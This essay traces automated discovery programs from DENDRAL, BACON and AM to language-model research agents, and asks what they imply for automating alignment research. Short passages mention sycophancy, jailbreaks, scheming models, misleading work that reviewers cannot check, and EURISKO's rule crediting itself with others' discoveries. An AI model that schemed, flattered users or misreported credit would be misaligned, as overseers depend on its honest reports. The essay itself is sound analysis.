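# What earlier automated discovery systems suggest about automating alignment research

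## What discovery programs do and what it means to automate alignment research

An automated discovery system is a program that proposes scientific or mathematical results and tests at least some of them itself. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s, first for chemistry and later for mathematics, physics, biology, drugs and materials. AI companies now also want to automate alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and of testing whether they do. They use AI agents, which are language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text) that can write and run code, read the results and decide what to try next. Decades of work on the older systems show which parts of research a machine can take over. It is less clear how much of this applies to alignment, because its results have to be checked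 differently from those in chemistry or yeast genetics.

### Discovery as search

Most builders of these programs have treated discovery as a search, an idea Herbert Simon proposed in 1966. In *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, Langley (2024) describes the task as follows. The program is given data, some knowledge of the field and a space of candidate laws or models, and it must find the candidates that describe or explain the data. It generates candidates as it goes, using a starting point and a set of operators, which are rules for turning one candidate into another. Together, the starting point and operators determine every candidate the program could propose. This search space is usually far too large to search completely, so the program also needs a rule for when to stop and heuristics, which are rules of thumb for suggesting, ranking or discarding candidates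 that don't guarantee a good result.

That describes the program's own work. Other work comes before and after it, and the whole process has five steps:

1. Framing: people choose the question, the data and the language in which the program will write its candidates.
2. Generation: the program produces candidates.
3. Scoring: a procedure, the scorer, gives each candidate a value, and the search tries to raise that value.
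4. Validation: a person, an experiment or another program checks the best candidates against something other than the score that selected them.
5. Comparison: someone finds out whether people already had the result, in which case it is a rediscovery.

The program BACON, which Langley published in 1981, looked for laws by combining measured quantities until some combination came out constant. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, is a convenient small example. Suppose people give a program like BACON the distance *D* of five planets from the Sun, in multiples of Earth's distance, and the period *P* of each planet's orbit, in years. They allow it to multiply and divide, and give it two heuristics, which are to try the ratio of two quantities that rise together and the product of two quantities when one rises as the other falls.

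| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*², which stays within about 0.2% of 1 for all five planets. The scorer only measures how nearly constant a column is, and the search stops here.

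Validation requires data from outside the table. Uranus was not used in the search, and its distance of 19.19 and period of 84.02 years give 1.001. Comparison requires only a quick library search, because Kepler published the law in 1619. In this example the program did the generating and scoring, and people did the rest. People had also decided beforehand to relate distance and period, leaving out mass, colour and the number of moons. It is fair to ask of any such system how much of the discovery lay in people's choice of variables.

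### From DENDRAL to research agents

The division of labour has moved over the decades. The main systems, with the dates of their principal publications, are these:

- 1969: DENDRAL, from Stanford, inferred the structure of organic molecules from their formulas and mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into.
- 1977: Douglas Lenat's AM generated mathematical concepts and conjectures.
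- 1981: BACON recovered numerical laws from the history of science.
- 1983: EURISKO, also by Lenat, extended the search to new heuristics.
- 1986: Don Swanson showed that separate literatures can hold an unnoticed hypothesis between them, linking fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through papers on blood viscosity.
- 2004 and 2009: Adam, a laboratory robot, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments and revised its hypotheses.
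- 2015: Eve applied the same loop to screening compounds for drugs.
- 2021: AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their amino-acid sequences.
- 2023 to 2026: research agents built on language models, such as Coscientist in chemistry, The AI Scientist in machine learning and Robin in biology, joined literature search, coding, analysis and the proposing of hypotheses or experiments into single workflows.

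In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) objects to calling all of the following systems "AI scientists", as people often do. A predictor such as AlphaFold answers a question that people have posed, in a format they have fixed, and does not design tests or form explanations. A research assistant helps with particular activities, such as finding papers or writing code, under close human direction. What King calls an agentic scientific system plans and carries out a computational study in several stages. A self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have set, commonly to optimise something such as a catalyst. King reserves "AI scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses, works out what they predict, tests the predictions and changes its beliefs accordingly, so a program does not qualify just by writing a paper.

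King led the work on Adam and Eve, and the scheme makes Adam the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, so readers may want to discount the genealogy a little. The distinctions are still useful because they depend on which steps people have handed over. King also grades autonomy from 0, where the program is an ordinary tool, to 5, where it picks important problems and invents new methods without human direction. At level 3, the system runs the whole loop of experiment, analysis and revision, but people set the question and the permitted actions. At level 4, it poses subsidiary questions within a broad field. The grades measure how much people intervene, not the quality of the work, and King notes that a level 3 system might find something important while a level 5 system produces trivial results.

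King's definition doesn't require a robot, because the experiments may be computational. Most alignment experiments consist of training or testing a model on a computer, so an agent with access to that computer can go through the loop without robotic lab equipment.

### What alignment and interpretability researchers study

A language model learns its behaviour in training, rather than following rules written by programmers. It learns first from text and then from further rounds of training meant to make it helpful and safe. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Because people don't always prefer the better answer, a model may learn to flatter users or agree with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment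 Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists sycophancy alongside deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Public benchmarks already measure failures of this sort.

The harder problem is aligning systems that no one can supervise well. If a model's work is too advanced for the people rating it, their ratings become unreliable. Researchers also worry about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. King considers it an advantage of science over business or war that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, but alignment researchers cannot assume this of the models they study.

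A second source of evidence is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour. Training sets the network's weights, a very large collection of numbers. When the network processes a sentence, it uses these weights to compute further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A researcher might record the activations while a model processes true and false statements, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe works on statements it was not trained on, the activations carry information that separates true from false. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Interpretability appeals to alignment researchers because its evidence does not depend on taking what the model says at face value.

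Not all alignment work looks like this. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments. Conceptual research means working out what "aligned" should mean and how one could measure it. Direct work is the engineering needed to make a particular system better aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to take on empirical work first, because it needs much the same skills as ordinary AI research, but classes benchmark design as conceptual, although in practice it is often the hardest part of an empirical project. In terms of the five steps, agents are likely to take over generation well before framing or scorer design.

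### The plan to delegate alignment research

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, argued for delegating alignment research to AI in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He argued that people don't need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Instead, they need a system capable and aligned enough to make more progress on it than they can, and a way to tell whether its work is good. His central claim is therefore that evaluating research is easier than generating it.

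The clearest support comes from computer science, where proposed solutions to a large class of problems can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no fast method of finding them exists in general. Leike adds that spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning a match, and that buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either. The example closest to research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

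A conference of this kind accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree on a little over 60% of papers. The 77% agreement is therefore a weaker signal than it first appears, and agreement between reviewers does not establish that a paper is right. Leike acknowledges that checking whether a squiggle is someone's genuine signature is harder than writing one's own, and that work an adversary has built to mislead may be much harder to check than honest work. It is also unclear how far checking remains easier than producing the work when the reviewer cannot run the code under review for fear of what it might do. Leike concedes that none of the examples proves the principle for alignment research. Perhaps the best reply to a sceptic is that if nobody can recognise a good alignment proposal, human researchers are in trouble as well,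 since the one who found a solution could not convince anybody else to use it.

Seven months later, OpenAI turned the idea into a research programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The plan allotted four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Automated searches would look for problematic behaviour and, through interpretability, for problematic internals. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. Both leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival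 AI company.

The idea of automating alignment research continued after the team ended. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith gives a reason to prefer it to relying on human labour alone. He argues that a safe system that does alignment research as well as the top human experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence could therefore build this system first and have fast, plentiful help with the remaining work. People need not withdraw from the research at that point. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for a separate, later stage at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound.

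What happens after the first such system is a matter of repetition. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out the scheme in order to criticise it. They number successive AI agents. Many copies of Agent *N*, working with human researchers, study how to align its more capable successor, Agent *N*+1, and their work feeds an overall safety assessment, an estimate of

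P(Agent *N*+1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent *N*+1, which then helps assess Agent *N*+2. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming and that each jump in capability is small enough for the current agent to do the research needed for the next one.

People do less as more of the research is automated. Early on, agents optimise against alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and put the safety assessment together. Later, the agents also invent the metrics and research directions and increasingly write the assessment, while people are in a position like that of a funding body reading reports on its grants. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think such an assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent were scheming, because of errors that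 reviewers would not notice.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are both pursuing versions of the plan. Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, 2026) describes agents that propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. The agents worked on a problem with an automatic score and did better on it than human researchers. The stated motive is that there are more promising research directions than researchers to follow them. These agents are at about level 3 on King's scale, since people set both the problem and the measure of success. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic later justified the work on the grounds that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

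OpenAI's 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher first, but the company now plans to start with a general automated AI researcher. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the target for the general researcher and says that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company reports that it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its longer-range concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get all the way to that point safely while keeping the systems aligned, as Fortune (2026) reported.

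## How AM's programming language shaped the mathematics it found

AM was a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in 1975 for his doctorate at Stanford to explore elementary mathematics. It defined new concepts, collected examples of them and recorded regularities in the examples as conjectures, but could not prove them. Lenat gave it no information about numbers. It started with sets and lists, and in about an hour of computing time it reached arithmetic, prime numbers and something close to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

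BACON could only combine the quantities people had put in its table, and the column headings show what those were. Lenat's influence on AM is harder to see, because part of it lay in the programming language he used, Lisp. He didn't publish this explanation until 1983, after years of trying to repeat AM's success in other subjects.

### What Lenat gave the program

AM started with 115 concepts. In his thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) compares them to what the psychologist Jean Piaget might have called prenumerical ideas. They included equality and several kinds of collection, such as sets and lists. They also included operations that insert, delete, join and intersect, and general operations for composing, inverting or restricting other operations. One kind of collection was the bag, which mathematicians call a multiset. Order does not matter in a bag but repetition does, so (a, a, b) and (a, b)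 are different bags.

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, such as definition, examples, generalisations, algorithms and worth. Most slots were blank at the start. All AM did was pick a slot and try to fill it, and new concepts came up along the way.

Heuristics guided how AM filled the slots. Lenat's counts range from 242 to 250, and he later settled on 243. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, and most were very general: if a concept has very few examples, try generalising it; if an operation is interesting, consider its inverse; look at extreme cases. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a concept or propose a task, and each proposed task had to include a reason.

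AM kept its proposed tasks on an agenda ordered by priority. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) gives the example of finding cases of set equality. When this task reached the top of the agenda, AM gathered the heuristics attached to set equality and to every more general concept. One of them was to run an operation on random members of its domain, so AM tested random pairs of objects for equality. Nearly all the pairs failed. Another heuristic then led AM to propose generalising set equality, because examples were rare and a slightly looser relation might be more interesting.

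Each reason for a task had a rating, and each concept had a worth on a scale up to 1,000. AM combined the two into the task's priority, which also set how much computer time the task could use. A concept's worth rose when AM found something unexpected about it.

Lenat tested how much AM's success depended on these ratings. *Results* (1976), a chapter of his thesis, describes an experiment in which he set the worth of every starting concept to 200. AM made much the same major discoveries in much the same order, but took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. Its behaviour collapsed only when he made the worths equal, kept every task that any heuristic had ever proposed, and had AM choose among them all at random.

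Removing a single concept could do more damage. Lenat reports in another chapter, *Evaluating AM* (1978), that AM never reached numbers when the concept of equality was removed. The ratings seem to have mainly affected how fast AM found things, while the starting concepts affected what it could find.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

Lenat published a task-by-task trace of one better-than-average run. AM began by collecting examples of sets, bags and lists and deriving some elementary set theory. For instance, it derived membership as the case where inserting *x* into *S* leaves *S* unchanged. AM then generalised equality.

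The usual Lisp test for whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then applies the same test to the rest of each list until both run out. Deleting the comparison of first elements leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length. Deleting the recursive step instead leaves only the comparison of first elements. AM produced both of these relations, along with some useless ones.

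The next step produced numbers. One of Lenat's starting concepts was an operation called Canonize, which takes two relations, one looser than the other, and searches for a function *f* such that

*x* and *y* satisfy the looser relation exactly when *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) satisfy the stricter one.

Here the looser relation was "same size" and the stricter one was equality, so *f* had to turn any two collections of the same size into identical ones. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this, since (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T). AM defined the set of all such bags of Ts, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

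Much of arithmetic followed when AM restricted the bag operations to bags of Ts. Joining (T, T) and (T, T, T) gives (T, T, T, T, T), or 2 + 3 = 5. Bag intersection gives the smaller of two numbers, and bag difference gives subtraction. Addition would have failed with sets, because a set cannot contain the same thing twice. The union of {T} with itself is {T}, so 1 + 1 would equal 1. In *EURISKO* (1983), his paper on AM's successor, Lenat conceded that the discovery of arithmetic has little significance because AM already had the bag, the natural structure for the inputs of arithmetic operations.

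AM got multiplication by replacing each element of one bag with a copy of another bag and pooling the contents, so two copies of (T, T, T) make six Ts. AM gave multiplication a high worth because it arrived at the same operation in three other ways, one of them repeated addition. Because (*x* × *y*) × *z* always equalled *x* × (*y* × *z*), AM let multiplication take a bag of numbers as its input. The inverse of multiplication then took any number and gave all the bags of numbers above 1 with that product. For 12, these are (12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (2, 2, 3).

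AM used this inverse to make an operation that the user renamed "Divisors". The heuristic about extreme cases then led it to numbers with very few divisors. In the excerpt Lenat printed for the handbook, AM found no number with 0 divisors, one with 1 divisor, 24 with 2 and 11 with 3. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised the ratings of the concepts involved, and the user told it to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

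AM next restricted the inverse of multiplication to bags of primes and found exactly one bag for each number it tried. The user named this the unique factorization theorem. This result also depended on using bags, because with lists 12 would have had three prime factorizations, with the 3 in three different places, and with sets the second 2 would have disappeared.

AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture by treating addition in the same way. In the trace, the inverse of addition takes a number and gives all the bags of positive numbers that add up to it. AM restricted the sums to even numbers and the bags to primes, and always found at least one bag. The user renamed this regularity "Goldbach's conjecture".

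Goldbach's conjecture, however, concerns exactly two primes, and no step in the trace limits the bags to two elements. Without that limit the claim is trivial, since every even number is a sum of 2s (8 = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2). The trace is a summary, so AM may have made the restriction in a step that Lenat left out. If it did not, the restriction that makes the conjecture interesting came from the person who named AM's result Goldbach's conjecture.

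The trace shows AM getting an algorithm from the user three times after its own methods had proved slow, although Lenat wrote that AM received no help from the user in this run. The algorithms were for square roots, the inverse of multiplication and divisors. None of them gave AM a new concept, but two were for steps that led directly to primes.

By Lenat's count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. He considered about 130 of them acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have looked into them, and about two dozen significant. He called the rest real losers, including an operation that tested whether *x* equals *y* and then inserted the answer, True or False, into a third set *z*. By his own judgment, AM's hit rate was therefore about 65% for acceptable concepts and about 12% for significant ones.

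### Why small edits to Lisp gave meaningful mathematics

In AM, a definition was a small Lisp program that took an object and returned True if the object belonged to the concept. AM made new concepts largely by modifying and combining these programs, and only afterwards looked for examples of the new concepts. Lenat illustrates this with "set of sets", which he defines by checking that *s* is a set and that every element of *s* is also a set. The table gives this definition in slightly simplified notation, followed by some one-step changes to it.

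| Edit | Definition | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| None | `(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))` | sets of sets |
| Put List for Set | `(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))` | lists of lists |
| Put Number for the last Set | `(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Number))` | sets of numbers |
| Put SOME for EVERY | `(AND (Set s) (SOME s Set))` | sets with at least one set among their elements |
| Delete the first condition | `(EVERY s Set)` | collections of any kind whose elements are all sets |

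The change from Set to List is Lenat's own example, and the other three are similar edits. Each produces something a mathematician could work with, even though the editing requires no knowledge of mathematics. In Lenat's example, AM assumed that the edited version was a more general concept, created a record for it and left the search for examples until later.

Lenat's explanation is that Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, and common mathematical functions take only a line or two of Lisp. If the useful concepts are short expressions, a program that generates short expressions will often produce them, even if it knows nothing about mathematics. On this account, AM was searching a space of "small Lisp predicates" rather than mathematical concepts, and Lenat wrote that its success then looks "much more like a fluke".

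The same account explains why AM became less productive. As it built new definitions out of earlier ones, they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the edits that had worked well began to produce useless results. As a toy calculation (not Lenat's), suppose that an edit has a 95% chance of leaving each line of a definition working. A three-line definition then still works after the edit about 86% of the time (0.95³), but a 60-line one does less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

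Some evidence points the other way. Lenat spent about a day adding a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive as before. It arrived at versions of parallel lines and of similar and congruent triangles, so its heuristics were plainly not made for numbers alone. But AM found these concepts by loosening definitions of equality, which is also how it had found numbers, and Lenat admits that many of its geometric conjectures were implausible.

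### The same edits applied to heuristics

In the 1970s Lenat instead blamed AM's decline on its inability to invent new heuristics. It could invent concepts, but its fixed rules became less useful as those concepts moved further from its starting point. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) describes the remedy that had seemed obvious at the time, which was to have the program explore heuristics too. This became EURISKO, now better known for winning a wargame tournament and for a rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

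EURISKO's early results were repeatedly terrible. It represented each heuristic by two slots, IF and THEN, each containing a large piece of Lisp, and in many heuristics one of these ran to more than a page. The editing operations that had turned sets of sets into lists of lists now had to work on dense code, where almost any change broke something.

Lisp alone was therefore not enough, and EURISKO's experiments on ordinary Lisp programs, including its own code, support this. Lisp has two tests for sameness. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, which is much faster, checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, and went through its own code exchanging one for the other. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless and most of those from EQUAL to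 EQ introduced bugs.

Lenat solved this problem by changing how the program wrote its heuristics. He looked for code that many IF and THEN slots shared, and gave each common element its own slot. Many rules printed a message as they finished, for example, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing there. One slot held a quick check of whether a rule might be relevant, and another held a slower, definite check. Others held the conjectures a rule would make or the concepts it would define. Eventually no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and according to Lenat the old editing operations again produced a high percentage of useful heuristics. EURISKO did part of this work itself, defining about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

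Even with small slots, some edits were not sensible. In one heuristic, EURISKO replaced an AND with an OR in the slot for the quick check. The check then marked the new rule as relevant much more often, but the rule was actually relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules to prevent the same mistake. One of these, which became a permanent part of the program, was never to replace AND with OR in an IF-type slot of a heuristic.

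EURISKO is the best evidence for Lenat's explanation, because the hit rate recovered when the representation changed, while the kinds of edit stayed roughly the same. But much else about the program also changed during the six years of work, so this was not a controlled experiment, and Lenat did not publish hit rates for heuristics before and after. He also calls his argument circular, because he drew his principles from the same successes and failures he used them to explain.

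EURISKO's results in mathematics were modest. Lenat, the mathematician Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50, and EURISKO used these to repeat many of AM's discoveries. It started with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another 1,000 over about 500 hours of running. It rated 200 of the new concepts interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. These 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

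One of the heuristics was to look for a fast algorithm for an inverse function before using the inverse even once. EURISKO derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is much faster than finding all the factorisations of a number. Three of the new slots dealt with functions that turned out to be constant, to return their input unchanged, or to be the same as the function they came from. Recognising such functions is useful mainly for discarding trivial results.

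None of the 11 heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, and AM had lacked heuristics of that kind. Lenat suggests that elementary mathematics may be so well explored that simple methods have little left to find, or that the rigid, traditional way he organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge may be to blame. If the second explanation is right, he had found a better language for heuristics but not for mathematics.

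### What the written account left out

Other researchers had trouble working out what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as a case study in the methodology of AI. They objected that researchers were building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating their theoretical content, which gave others no stable base to build on. They went through Lenat's account in detail and found places where it was unclear or did not match the program.

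Lenat drafted a point-by-point reply and conceded a good deal. He strongly agreed with the critics' general moral and only wished they had dissected somebody else's program. When they asked how AM handled the heuristics that suggest new tasks, he answered that he had kept them in one long list and that AM ran them all whenever the priority of its best task fell below a threshold, but that their place in the program had changed from month to month. He accepted that some headings in the thesis's catalogue of heuristics were wrong. He also explained that the catalogue's 243 rules did not match 243 pieces of code. He had often written several rules as a single lump, so in one sense the program had about 150, some of them very big. But he defended his description of the control loop and said that the rules were the complicated part.

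Lenat's most important concession was that the passages the critics had found obscure, which concerned writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, were central to why AM worked. AM had in fact started out as a thesis on automatic programming. He insisted that what he had called "hacks" were pieces of knowledge about Lisp, not tricks for obtaining particular mathematical results. Even so, a reader of the thesis could easily have credited the mathematical heuristics with results that came from the code-writing.

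It is hard to say how to divide the credit. Lenat wanted to record how often AM used each heuristic and what resulted, but he explains in *Evaluating AM* that he could not easily do so because he had woven many of them together in the code. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up to find out why it succeeded and failed. This seems too harsh on Lenat, who spent years on a successor and published an unflattering explanation of his own best result. But Dietterich's complaint does hold for the heuristics, since nobody measured their separate contributions.

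### A rule that could work only once

Ken Haase, at MIT, rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO before writing his own discovery program, Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that a program can keep discovering only if it can use the concepts it forms as inputs to the same rules that formed them. He calls this closure.

Part of the reason is the number of definitions a program can form. With 115 concepts and one way of combining two of them, it can form at most 115², or about 13,000, new definitions. It can go further only if it can combine the new definitions too, which allows up to about 178 million in the next round. The program then needs heuristics to choose among them, but it does not run out of definitions to try.

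Some of AM's rules satisfied the condition. One rule took two concepts that shared some but not most of their examples and defined their overlap as a new concept. AM could then compare that overlap with other concepts in the same way. Canonize, the rule that led AM to numbers, did not satisfy the condition. Haase found that it could detect only a few ways in which collections differ, such as the order of their elements or the addition, deletion or alteration of an element. A bag of Ts has no internal structure of this kind, since its elements are all alike. Once AM had produced numbers, Canonize had nothing left to work on, and AM never used it again.

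Haase also thinks that Lenat added a mathematical idea when he renamed the bags of Ts as numbers. Mathematically, the number 3 can stand for the whole class of collections with three elements. AM had only a token for that class, the bag (T, T, T), and a person supplied the connection between the token and the class. With Cyrano's version of the rule, the program forms the class itself. Haase expected Cyrano to build further concepts from there, such as groups of numbers that leave the same remainder on division, or fractions formed from pairs of numbers. Cyrano had not yet done this in 1987, so Haase's explanation of AM's limitation is better supported than his proposed fix.

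Haase's diagnosis is compatible with Lenat's. AM's definitions were getting longer, its heuristics were getting less relevant, and the rule that produced its biggest step could not produce another. Haase's point is perhaps the most useful for judging other systems, because one can often check it by examining what a program's rules produce and accept.

### Representations that nobody designed

When a system's designer chose its representation, a high hit rate may mean that the search is good, or that the designer found a language in which good results are short and easy to reach. Choosing such a language is legitimate. Lenat came to think that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics, and he listed a natural language for the subject among the things that make a field ripe for automated discovery. But people did much of the work of finding a suitable representation,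 and they may have to do it again for the next field, as Lenat did when he moved from sets to heuristics.

A language model depends much less on a designer's choice of vocabulary than AM did, because its training text already includes multisets, Goldbach's conjecture and nearly everything else in elementary mathematics. It has also learned which changes to a long program or argument tend to make sense, so longer definitions should not ruin its hit rate the way they ruined AM's. And because it reads and writes ordinary text and code, it can at least take its own results as input, though it may not build anything worthwhile on them.

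It is harder to tell what people supplied to a language model than what they supplied to AM. Lenat could print a list of all 115 starting concepts, and a reader can see that the bag was one of them. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, so when it proposes an idea, it is difficult to tell whether the idea was already in its training text. People may also still choose the problem and how to score results, as they did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments.

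A borrowed vocabulary may also fit a new subject badly. Words such as "goal", "belief" and "deception" come from describing people, and it is an open question how well they describe what happens inside a neural network. Lenat could tell that Lisp was a poor language for heuristics because EURISKO kept producing plainly useless rules. A language model's proposals are likely to read well even if its words fit the subject badly, so researchers might take much longer to notice the problem.

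## How chosen data and variables shaped the laws that programs found

AM made up its own examples, so Lenat influenced its results through its language and starting concepts. BACON worked on measurements that people chose. They decided which quantities to give it and in what form, and in one case they invented the numbers. BACON's builders and their critics argued over who had really made the discoveries. People have had the same argument about equation-finding programs ever since, including language models that may have been trained on textbooks that contain the law.

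### What BACON could do with a table

BACON needed only three rules to relate two quantities. Two were the ratio and product rules from the Kepler example, and the third proposed a law whenever a term stayed nearly constant. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, explain that BACON treated each ratio or product it defined exactly like a measured term. This let it get from planetary distances and periods to Kepler's third law with three new columns.

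BACON reaches Galileo's law of falling bodies in two divisions. Langley and Zytkow list six fall times, from 0.1 to 0.6, and the distance an object falls in each. Distance *D* and time *T* rise together, so the program tries *D*/*T*. That ratio still rises with *T*, so it divides by *T* again, and *D*/*T*² stays between 9.75 and 9.83. The data are idealised and have no units. If they are in metres and seconds, a real object would fall only half as far, and the constant would be about 4.9. BACON would have found the same form of law with either set of distances, because it compared the numbers only with one another.

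BACON.4, a later version, could handle more than two quantities. One of its laws was Black's law, which gives the final temperature *T*f when two substances are mixed:

(*c*₁*M*₁ + *c*₂*M*₂)*T*f = *c*₁*M*₁*T*₁ + *c*₂*M*₂*T*₂

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the masses, *T*₁ and *T*₂ the starting temperatures, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the specific heats (the heat needed to warm a unit mass of each substance by one degree). BACON.4 varied *T*₂ alone and found that the final temperature followed a straight line. It then changed *T*₁ and repeated the experiment. The program used the slopes and intercepts of these lines as data for the next round, and worked through both masses in the same way.

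The substances were harder to handle because BACON.4 had only their names, which it could not use in arithmetic. It gave each substance a number copied from one of the slopes it had already found. This was circular at first, because the numbers had to fit the slope they came from. But they also fitted two other slopes, and they still fitted when mercury replaced water as the other substance in the mixture. With water at 1.0, the number was 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol. These numbers are the substances' specific heats, which were not in the table.

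People still supplied the quantities and the values to try, and BACON.4 ran through every combination without using early results to choose later measurements. It also could not find where a law stopped holding. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, automated the search for these limits. After finding a law, it increased one quantity in ever larger steps until the law failed, then located the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval.

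In a simulated experiment with 0.1 kg of water at 30 degrees and 5 kg of mercury, FAHRENHEIT found that the law held when the mercury's starting temperature was between −18 and 142 degrees. Putting those limits into the law gives final temperatures of about 0 and 100 degrees. The program had in effect found water's freezing and boiling points, though its data had no column for either.

### The objection that people had done the hard part

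In the best-known criticism of BACON, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that the program skipped "high-level perception", their term for making sense of complex data at a conceptual level, by starting from data that people had already organised. In their view, researchers cannot excuse this by assuming that a separate module will organise the data later, because perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking.

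Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them. BACON's builders knew which two columns of data mattered because Kepler had already identified them. Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, a set of extracts from the paper, includes the statement that BACON works only in "a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data".

The history partly supports this objection. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer compares BACON's rediscoveries with records of how scientists first found the same laws. Kepler thought of his third law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation and came back to it on 15 May. By then he had spent seventeen years working with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. He had also tried to match the planets' orbits to the five regular solids nested inside one another, and to musical proportions. Heeffer concludes that Kepler usually took a proportion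 from mathematics and tested it against observations, whereas BACON started from the observations. That Kepler found the third law this way is an inference, since he did not record how the idea came to him.

Kepler's work on refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water, is better documented. Under the law he was looking for, the sine of the angle at which light arrives, divided by the sine of the angle at which it continues, is the same for every ray. In 1604 he correctly guessed that some ratio between two lines in a drawing of the light ray would stay constant. Heeffer counts eleven ratios that Kepler considered and rejected. He missed one in the same drawing that works. BACON.4 received the sines as input, so it started with the quantities Kepler had failed to find.

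The measurements available at the time might also have led a program to the wrong law. For centuries the main authority on refraction was a set of tables by Ptolemy, from the second century. Heeffer ran them through ordinary curve-fitting software and found that they fit a quadratic formula perfectly. For light passing from air into water, the formula is

*r* = (33*n* − *n*²)/4,

where *r* is the angle in water in degrees and *n* is the angle in air in tens of degrees. The table compares some of Ptolemy's figures with this formula and with the sine law, using the modern value of 1.33 for water.

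| Angle in air | Ptolemy's angle in water | Quadratic formula | Sine law |
|---|---|---|---|
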